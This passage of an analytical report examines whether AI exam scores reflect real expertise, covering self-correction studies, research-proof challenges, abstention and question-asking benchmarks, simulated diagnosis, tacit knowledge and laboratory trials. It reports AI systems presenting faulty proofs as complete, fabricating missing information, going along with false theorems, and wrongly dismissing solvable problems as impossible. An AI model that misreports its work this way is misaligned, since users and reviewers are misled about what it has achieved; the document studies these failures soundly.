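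GPT-4 is long out of date, and later research suggests that part of the problem was habit. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models with the same error placed either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models were much worse at correcting it in their own answer. This loss, which the paper calls a blind spot, averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average when the researchers added "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct these errors but rarely did so in their own text. The researchers attribute this to training data with few examples of writers stopping to correct themselves.

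This experiment is limited evidence about real mistakes because the researchers planted the errors. An error that comes from a model's own misunderstanding of the subject should be harder for it to find. Every test answer also contained an error, so the experiment couldn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, the problem that hurt GPT-4's performance in 2023.

More recent models write "wait" without prompting when they reason at length, and they catch some slips this way. But they still seem lenient with their own finished work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ansatz, a system in which several AI agents work on a mathematics problem and save intermediate results for later use. In one experiment, the agents reviewed their own results before saving them and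 rejected three of 831. An agent that had not written the arguments then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20.

The 20 rejections don't give an overall error rate, because Jiang and colleagues didn't choose the 206 results at random. On the four problems where the verifier reviewed every available result, it rejected four of 81, or about 5%. The agents had presumably dropped some bad ideas before submitting, so they may have caught more of their mistakes than the three rejections suggest. The verifier is also a model, and some of its rejections may be false alarms. Even so, a fresh reader objected much more often than the agents that wrote the results, even though those agents had already had a chance to object.

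A fresh reader can find a mistake without being a better model. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for proofs together, describes one attempt in which a Gemini agent wrongly declared a problem solved. A separate Gemini agent, acting as a verifier, found fatal flaws in the argument, and so did a GPT agent. The log also shows a rejection from a Claude agent, but that agent had only returned a technical error, so anyone counting rejections would have wrongly concluded that three checkers found the mistake instead of two.

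### Faulty proofs presented as complete

An expert who can't finish a proof is supposed to admit it. The three rounds so far of First Proof, the challenge with unpublished research problems, give some idea of how often AI systems submit a faulty proof as if it were complete.

The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems and said at least five were probably correct, but experts found a mistake in one the company had been confident about, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some solutions were almost impossible for people to check.

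For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves and had at least two specialists referee each proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built around existing models. The editors passed 17 of the 39 proofs as correct or needing only minor revisions. About five of the 22 failed proofs included a statement that they were incomplete, although one of these then continued as if the problem were solved. Of the roughly 34 proofs presented as complete, half failed.

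These counts come from the editors' summaries, which may not mention every admission. One system, Princeton's Momus, had technical faults and produced nine of the failures. Excluding that system, about 11 of 27 supposedly complete proofs failed.

The referees noticed that the systems tended to prove routine steps in great detail and hurry over the hardest ones. On a problem set by the mathematician Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that it wrongly attributed to one of Guth's own papers. The theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove. On another problem, it claimed a complete proof but misquoted a result at the decisive step, an error that the editors thought a non-specialist would struggle to notice. The summaries of its five failures do not mention it admitting to any of them. This may be partly because its instructions included "do not return until a complete proof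 is achieved".

In the third round, in October, the organisers tried to discourage bluffing. A wrong proof could lose marks, while a blank page or a result the system admitted was partial scored zero. Five systems took part, and First Proof (2026) reports that thirty experts graded the work. A proof counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| System | Correct | Submitted but below 0.5 | Not submitted |
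|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, was the only system to leave any problem blank. If its five withheld attempts were all wrong, it recognised five of its seven failures. GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many problems but withheld none of its three failures, and Humanize, built on the open model Kimi K3, submitted ten proofs with major errors. In this small sample, how well a system solved problems had little to do with whether it withheld bad solutions. However, Siege may have withheld some correct proofs, and the systems may have acknowledged that some of their low-scoring submissions were partial.

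ProofCouncil, which combines Astra with models from Anthropic and Google, made the fewest mistakes. In such systems, other models check the main model's work and send it back to try again (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). This may explain the two extra problems ProofCouncil solved, but it cost $1,888 to run, against $36 for Astra alone. Building a larger system around a model doesn't always help. MerLean was also built on Astra and solved three fewer problems than Astra alone.

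A model's exam score is therefore some guide to how well it will find mistakes in other people's work, an ability that has improved as models have become more capable. The score is probably a better guide to how well a model can repair its own work when a proof checker points out the mistakes, since the model only has to find a better answer. It is a poor guide to whether the model will notice its own mistakes unaided. More accurate models submit fewer faulty proofs, but mainly because they make fewer mistakes. A hospital has no proof checker for diagnoses, so it would do better to give the patient's notes to a second model, or to the same model in a new conversation, than to ask the first whether it is sure.

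## Recognising bad questions and choosing good ones

An examiner makes sure that every question has an answer and that candidates have the facts they need to find it, but clients and patients don't. For example, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram might ask a pharmacist how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A good pharmacist first asks what the dog weighs, because a 10 kg dog needs 50 mg and a 30 kg dog needs 150 mg. In research, experts also have to decide which questions are worth answering.

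### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) introduces its test with the dog owner's question. It tests whether models notice that a question has no definite answer, using more than 35,000 questions that nobody could answer, at least as they stand. Some lack a necessary fact or assume something false. Others ask about matters of taste, events after the model's training, or things that nobody knows.

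The researchers made some of these unanswerable questions by taking mathematics and science questions from existing tests and keeping only the final sentence. "A baker makes 240 rolls and sells 150. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" A model passes if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing.

The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, did almost perfectly on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but almost never declined to answer on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference to how well models recognised unanswerable questions. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with about fifty times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest, was hardly better on average. More accurate models did better on school mathematics with missing facts, but worse on questions about events after their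 training.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason at length made them worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where this training is meant to help most. When the researchers gave one of them, s1.1, more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell. The reasoning models often made up the information a question lacked and then solved the resulting problem.

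Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for right answers makes them worse at abstaining, just as it can make them poorly calibrated. They found some support in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

The evidence on reasoning has several weaknesses. It comes mainly from two pairs of fairly small open models, and varying how long OpenAI's o1 reasoned gave mixed results. A small language model graded the replies. Its grades were correct for about 88% of a sample that people also graded, but none of those replies came from the two reasoning models. All the models are also old by now, and developers have since had time to change what their training rewards.

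Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty, but two of their results suggest that part of the problem is habit. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer. Telling models when not to answer also made them abstain more, without a significant increase in needless refusals. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. If so, the models were better at recognising bad questions than their answers showed, but that doesn't help someone who sees only the answer.

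### Proofs of false theorems

A false premise is harder to notice when the user sounds sure of it. The product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6, but suppose a student asks for a proof that it is always divisible by 12. The claim looks plausible because it works for 2 × 3 × 4, 3 × 4 × 5 and 4 × 5 × 6, but 1 × 2 × 3 is 6. A good teacher would point out the counterexample instead of writing a proof with a hidden mistake.

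*BrokenMath* (2025) tests how models respond when asked to prove false theorems. A language model altered theorems from advanced competitions to make them false but still plausible, and an expert checked the results. The worst response is to try to prove the false statement, and the best is to disprove it and recover the original theorem. The paper treats the failure as sycophancy, the tendency to accept whatever a user claims. Several remedies reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

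A model may remember the true version of a competition theorem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test that draws on new research papers every month. A model gets no points if it claims to prove the false statement and three if it points out that the statement is false. The prompt asks the model to "attempt to" prove the statement, so a model that does not fake a proof is still following its instructions. This is fairer than telling a system to keep going until it has a complete proof, as the organisers of First Proof's second round did.

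### Finding the right question to ask

Once an expert has noticed that something is missing, she has to work out what to ask. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested this with problems in which one more fact would settle the answer. In a simple case, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many she has now. As an equation, this is

y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

where y is the number she has now, x₀ the number she started with and x₁ the number she ate. The right question is how many eggs she started with. Asking how many she ate is useless because the problem already gives that number.

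Models chose from a list of possible questions. The best models of 2024 and early 2025 chose a right question more than 80% of the time on school mathematics, but only 40% to 50% of the time on logic puzzles and on planning problems about stacking blocks. The lists were much longer for the harder tasks, with an average of 46 options in planning compared with about four in mathematics. Random guessing would take about 18 tries on average to find a right question in planning, so the models did far better than chance.

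Models often picked the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of the same problem. This makes sense because a model can solve a complete problem by combining the facts it has, whereas to find a missing fact it may have to work backwards from the answer and check which unknown everything else depends on. On planning problems, models also rarely chose "not sure" when the researchers offered it.

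QuestBench is still easier than most consultations because it supplies the list of questions, and one answer is always enough. Li and colleagues point out that a problem with several missing facts becomes a QuestBench problem once only one fact is still missing, so QuestBench scores are an upper limit for longer enquiries.

### Diagnosis by question and test

Doctors have to think of their own questions, and usually need to ask more than one. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, built at Microsoft, that is closer to this situation. The test turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. Each begins with a few sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions,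 order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file but reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If either orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. Nori and colleagues added this because a reply of "not available" would have hinted that the line of enquiry was wrong.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency.

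*Science* published the latest results in October 2026, which include a second set of 325 more typical cases from emergency department records. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses, as reported by ICT&amp;health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
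|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% with reference works, 22% without |
| Emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

These scores depend on both medical knowledge and good questions, and the 2025 version of the study helps separate the two. With only brief instructions, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the difficult cases correctly but ordered tests costing an average of $7,850 per case. When o3 played the panel of five doctors without a spending limit, it diagnosed 81.9% correctly at an average of $4,735. The panel therefore improved o3's accuracy only slightly but made its testing much cheaper. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel.

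In one of these cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered early that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and the panel confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795. A language model can evidently ask the question an expert would ask, but o3 did so here only when instructed to weigh several explanations.

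The comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone on cases from every branch of medicine. Many would normally have referred such patients to a specialist, but the test gives no credit for referrals. The gain from 22% to 36% with reference works also suggests that a good part of the gap was due to knowledge of rare diseases, not to the choice of questions.

The simulation also leaves out much of what makes questioning patients difficult. The gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, whereas real patients misunderstand questions, feel too embarrassed to answer or leave out important symptoms, as many participants in the randomised trial did. All the patients in the published cases were ill, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The emergency cases are more ordinary, but they come from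 admission records, which presumably leave out people whom doctors examined and sent home. The simulation doesn't account for the discomfort of a biopsy or a week's wait for a result either.

As EconoTimes points out, the study didn't establish whether patients would do any better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

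### Solving a problem and choosing one

In all these tests, someone else has chosen the problem, but researchers have to find their own. Physicists have recently compared the skill of finding problems with the ability to calculate.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, from fluid flow to black holes. Each has an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. Many are variations on published work. One problem is to calculate a black hole's Page time, which is roughly when information starts to come back out of it. A published paper contains a similar calculation in five dimensions, but the problem is set in four. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days without AI.

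They gave the problems to five agents, once with web access and once without. All the agents could write and run their own programs.

| Model behind the agent | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web access, Astra solved 98% of the problems at an average cost of less than $3 each. Chandra and colleagues believe their problems are more advanced on average than those in earlier collections such as CritPt. Each agent had only one attempt per problem in each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the researchers can't rule out that some answers leaked.

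At first Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the physicists who had set them, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Since the answers are hard to guess, this is strong evidence that Astra had done the calculations properly. But Astra was solving the problems, not reviewing anyone's solutions, so this isn't evidence that it can detect errors in a colleague's work.

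Without web access, Astra failed four problems and wrongly rejected two of them as impossible. It solved both when it could search the web. Models in AbstentionBench made the opposite mistake, answering questions that had no answer. A physicist who trusted Astra's verdict would have abandoned two solvable problems. Developers who train models to challenge bad questions also need to check how often those models reject good ones.

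The only problem that none of the five agents solved in either condition was also one of the least straightforward. It gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that produces it, and the intended solution involved some play on the wording of the question. Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers sometimes have to find the physics behind slightly imprecise data, even if this means bending some rules. But the person who set the problem knew how the curve had arisen and the agents didn't, and one problem is very little evidence.

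Chandra and colleagues don't conclude that Astra is an expert physicist. A physicist first needs a theory, then a good question about it, and then a way to turn that question into a calculation. The test gives Astra problems for which these steps are already done. Chandra and colleagues had also advised contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them, so few of the problems would have been worth choosing for their own sake.

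They judge from working with agents that current ones lack physicists' "taste" in problems. When they asked agents for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a person might find uninteresting. In their experience, agents are also not good at switching from a problem that is too hard to a simpler one that is equally interesting, as good researchers often do.

They add that they base these judgements on experience and conversations and can't quantify them, and that other researchers may have had different experiences. The agents' lack of taste is therefore an informed impression, unlike the 98%, which was measured. The impression deserves some weight, because physicists who use agents every day would probably notice if the agents kept proposing excellent projects. However, physicists only partly agree about what makes a problem interesting, and an agent might propose better problems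 with different instructions.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues tested a related skill. They randomly assigned project ideas, some from other experts and the rest from a language model, to 43 researchers who work on language technology. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers then judged the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

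Reviewers tended to prefer the model's ideas before anybody carried them out. Afterwards, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures. An idea can look original on paper and still make a disappointing project, so a model's proposals need to be tried out before anyone credits it with good judgement. The model in this study is long out of date, and 43 projects is a small sample. Si and colleagues also set the broad topics for both the experts and the model, so the study didn't test how well either chooses a topic.

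## Know-how that written answers may not show

Physicists who think AI agents lack taste in research problems find it hard to explain what taste is. Bakers have the same trouble explaining how they know when to stop kneading dough. If experts can't put part of their knowledge into words, a written exam can't test that part directly, and a model trained on text may never have learned it.

### Knowing how and knowing that

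In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. He called the opposite view the "intellectualist legend". On that view, a cook who makes a good omelette first recalls the right instructions and then follows them. Ryle objected that people can also recall instructions well or badly. If recalling them well required further instructions, the cook would need still more instructions to recall those, and could never start cooking.

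According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ryle's view became the standard one. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, traces the current debate to a 2001 reply by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson. In their view, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows to be a way to ride one. But she may be able to convey this knowledge only by getting on the bicycle and saying "like this". So even if Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how is knowledge of facts, she might not be able to write those facts down in an exam.

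The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Computers can now recognise faces too, because they were trained on large numbers of photographs rather than given written rules. A machine can therefore sometimes learn from examples what people can't explain.

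In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts don't act by following rules, so programs built out of rules could not match them. That argument is weaker against language models, which learn mostly from examples. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) even argues that they can have tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, which requires only that a system implicitly represents a rule and that this affects its behaviour. A model could know the meaning of a word in this sense without having anything like a baker's feel for dough. Dreyfus also argued that a computer would need a body to have human-like intelligence, and learning from examples does not answer that objection.

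### A laser that nobody could copy from papers

The sociologist Harry Collins found that physicists depend on know-how too. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, which it had kept secret for two years. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) considered the laser a good way to study how knowledge spreads, because it is easy to tell whether a laser works. He interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later at five in North America.

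Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser and could not find out why it failed.

Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the builders also did not fully know which details mattered. The laser used a heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then so long that it had too much inductance (opposition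 to changes in current) for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the capacitor in a metal frame close to the electrode and copied the arrangement, whether or not they understood why it worked.

The experts also insisted on details that did not matter. One laboratory gave others the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. An American laboratory used pieces of aluminium banister rail as electrodes, with complete success.

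Collins left open whether someone could build the laser from publications. Many of the early articles were short and served mainly to establish who had been first. He mentions a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but one laboratory that tried to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), Collins also gives missing know-how as part of the reason Western scientists took twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality of sapphire.

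### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what experts could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that anybody needs to hear it. The length of the laser's wire was one example. Once physicists understood the problem, they could explain it in a sentence.

Somatic tacit knowledge is know-how held in the body, such as a cyclist's sense of balance. A physicist can write equations for how a bicycle stays upright, but a beginner who reads them will still fall off.

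Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a community. To ride safely through a city, a cyclist has to know what its drivers expect of each other, and these expectations differ from place to place and change over time. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book on the subject, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society and sees individuals as drawing on it.

Scientists use collective knowledge to decide what to read. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper in which he claimed to link gamma-ray bursts to gravitational waves, the ripples in space that he believed he had detected years earlier. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls asking physicists in the field about the paper and finding that only he had read it. Weber's reputation had fallen so far that his colleagues ignored a paper that would have looked impressive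 to an outsider. In 2015 a large preprint server's automatic screening program still accepted it.

### Passing as a physicist

Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and found that he could discuss their work with them in detail although he couldn't do it himself. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) calls this fluency interactional expertise and distinguishes it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field. Most physicists have both, while a science journalist may have only interactional expertise.

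In *Expertise revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) suggest that someone could acquire interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field as well as its practitioners do, purely by talking to them. One example is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently about a world she had hardly been able to handle. Her case counts against Dreyfus's claim about bodies, though his defenders reply that she still had a body, with a front and a back. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks's account is not reliable evidence, because he wrote it for another purpose.

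Collins tested the claim on himself. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to tell which came from the real physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins. He understood the questions, but by his own account he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus.

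The test shows that a person can answer technical questions as well as an expert, in the judgement of other experts, without being able to do the expert's job. Collins could not repair a detector, even though his answers might have suggested that he could. His case is a human example of something very close to matching experts on an exam without having their practical skill.

The experiment on Collins doesn't prove that people who can answer physics questions but can't do physics are common. Nearly everybody who can answer questions like these is a physicist, so good answers are still strong evidence that a person can do physics. Collins, like the housepainter who taught himself physics, was an exception because he had learned the field in an unusual way, through about ten years of conversation. The same gap between answers and skills could be normal among language models, but an experiment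 on a sociologist can't establish whether it is.

The test's rules also banned mathematics, and an editor removed obvious signs of each writer's style. A single calculation would have exposed Collins, but GPT-6 Astra could do one easily. If models lack practical skills, the skills they lack are not the same ones Collins lacked.

In 2015 Collins repeated the test with more people and a marking scheme. He answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three other physicists and astronomers from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32.

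| Who answered | Average mark from gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from social scientists outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

This version is more informative than the original because it shows that the questions were hard. Even professional physicists from neighbouring fields did badly on them, so Collins could not have done so well by relying on general knowledge. The markers from outside the field could barely tell experts from anyone else, and a hospital manager who judges a model by how its answers sound may have the same difficulty. But only four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers, and Collins is only one case.

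Collins had seen less of the physicists by then, and some of his knowledge was out of date. He confidently explained why a future detector should be underground. His explanation had been correct ten years earlier, but the physicists had since changed their minds without his noticing.

### What a model can learn from text

People eventually write down much of what experts leave unsaid, in manuals, student notes and online discussions of why an experiment failed. Language models are trained on far more of this material than any person could read. Someone who thinks matching experts on exams shows expertise can therefore argue that models have already learned most relational tacit knowledge.

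Collins pointed out in a 1974 paper that even school algebra depends on unspoken rules. For example, *x* means the same in chalk as in print, and it may stand for one number in this problem and another in the next. Nobody learns these rules from a list. Models now use symbols correctly in long proofs, so they must have picked up a great deal of such knowledge from examples.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, accept that relational knowledge can become explicit. They reply that science keeps producing new unwritten knowledge, which scientists first share in conversations that models can't access. For example, a model can now learn from Collins's books that physicists ignored Weber's paper, but it may have no way to find out which of this month's papers physicists are ignoring.

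Collins and Thorne also claim, more ambitiously, that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write more for them to learn from. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a silly version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between three doors, but about a year later models could solve it. Collins and Thorne attribute this to people having discussed the new version in writing, or to corrections by the developers. That may be true of one puzzle, but it can't explain the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because there was no solution to discuss. They also wrote that models had reached PhD level in searching the literature but not in original thought, and within months models were disproving and proving famous conjectures. These results don't refute their narrower point about unwritten knowledge at the frontier of research.

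Some experts' work depends little on bodily knowledge. A mathematician's main product is a written proof, so an AI system that produces an important new one has done the work of the field as well as talked about it. Software and much of tax advice are similar. Collective knowledge may still matter a lot in such work. A barrister, for instance, has to know which arguments will irritate a particular judge.

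### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work requires manual skill, and AI companies already test models on the practical knowledge behind it. The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* include one called "Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting". Questions of this kind are typically about what went wrong in an experiment or how to fix it. But someone must already have put the knowledge into words for the answers to be marked, so these tests mostly measure knowledge that people can put into words but usually don't.

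Models do well on such tests and can help beginners with them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use language models got more than 17% of computer-based biology tasks right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet.

The results were much less clear when novices had to do the work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet and the best models of mid-2025, and the other half had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The researchers assessing the results did not know which group each person was in.

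Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Experts had predicted 27%, and experienced forecasters had predicted 12%.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest that the models helped a little. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. An analysis combining all the tasks, which the researchers planned only after the trial, estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

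The results only partly support the idea that the novices failed because models can't pass on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands, which fits this explanation. Other results don't fit. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the group without models managed it, and 69% of the group with them. On another task, the models often gave wrong information about which materials to use, which is a failure of factual knowledge.

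The trial also measured how well models can teach, which is different from what they know. An excellent baker might fail to teach a beginner by text message. As in the trial of medical advice, no group consulted a human expert through the same kind of chat window, so the trial does not show whether an experienced biologist would have done better. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

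### Robots as hands

If a model lacks only the physical means to do laboratory work, engineers can connect it to robots. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an early example, Coscientist, which combined GPT-4 with document search, code execution and automated laboratory equipment. Its tasks included finding better conditions for a widely used type of chemical reaction. The survey classes Coscientist as semi-autonomous and concludes that such systems can carry out parts of the cycle of designing, running and analysing experiments with a limited set of equipment.

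Newer systems do more of the research cycle. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to a robot called Eve. The resulting laboratory studies brewer's yeast, generating hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and interpreting the results with little human help. The report comes from the university's own news service, but the work it describes goes far beyond talking fluently about biology. By Collins and Evans's definition, the whole system has some contributory expertise.

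Collins and Thorne's account helps explain why robots can do this work. They distinguish actions that people can reproduce by repeating the same movement, such as a salute, from actions that have to change with the social situation, such as a greeting. Measuring out a fixed volume of liquid is the first kind of action. Collins and Thorne also expect machines to be useful in sciences like molecular biology, where the methods are so settled that research consists of solving one set puzzle after another. Building a TEA laser in 1970 would have been harder for a robot, because the laser's inventors couldn't yet tell which details mattered.

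Scientists also have to judge the results of their experiments. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, became well known for producing new ones. In January 2026, its creators published a correction that revised their claims about how new the materials were and whether the syntheses had worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that robots, databases and machine learning can work together, but does not treat its count of new materials as reliable.

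Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, acknowledges that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but describes the evidence that such systems can form a hypothesis, test it by experiment and then improve it as "still often anecdotal". A mathematical system can check thousands of attempts cheaply, but each biological experiment is slow and expensive and may answer only part of a question. An AI system in a laboratory therefore gets much less of the quick, clear feedback that weather forecasters learn from.

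Robot laboratories also still rely on human know-how. Engineers design and calibrate the machines, and *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run day and night while graduate students deal with the faults. A model that directs such a laboratory can do experiments that Collins never could, but a hospital that bought the same model without the robots and the students would get only its ability to discuss the work.

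## From exam questions to projects that last for days

An experiment is usually one step in a project, and projects take much longer than exam questions. An examiner might give the length of a heart clinic's waiting list and the number of patients it sees each day, then ask how long a new patient will wait. Answering takes one division. An analyst hired to shorten the wait has a much harder job.

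Her work has many steps that depend on one another, so if she counts cancelled appointments as kept when she starts in the first week, every later figure will be wrong. The situation also changes while she works, for instance when one of the cardiologists resigns. The hospital hasn't decided whether it wants a shorter average wait or fewer very long ones. Nobody tells her when she has finished, so she has to judge whether another week of work would improve the plan.

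### How errors add up

The simplest model of long work deals only with the dependent steps. If a worker gets each step right with probability p, the project has n steps, and a single wrong step ruins it, then

chance of success = p^n

Getting 90% of the questions right is an excellent result on many exams. But someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step project correctly only about 35% of the time, because 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

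People also notice some of their mistakes in time to fix them. If the worker catches and repairs a share r of her errors, the chance that a step ends up right is

p + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.9 and r = 0.8, this is 0.98. The chance of completing all ten steps correctly rises to 0.98^10, or 82%.

| Steps that end up right | 10-step project | 50-step project | 100-step project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
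| 98% (90% at first, with 80% of errors repaired) | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.8% (99% at first, with 80% of errors repaired) | 98% | 90% | 82% |

A colleague who gets 95% of steps right at the first attempt but never repairs a mistake would complete the ten-step project only 60% of the time. She would do better than the first worker on quick questions but worse on the project. Exam marks mostly reflect p, while success on long projects also depends heavily on r, so two candidates with equal marks could perform very differently on long projects.

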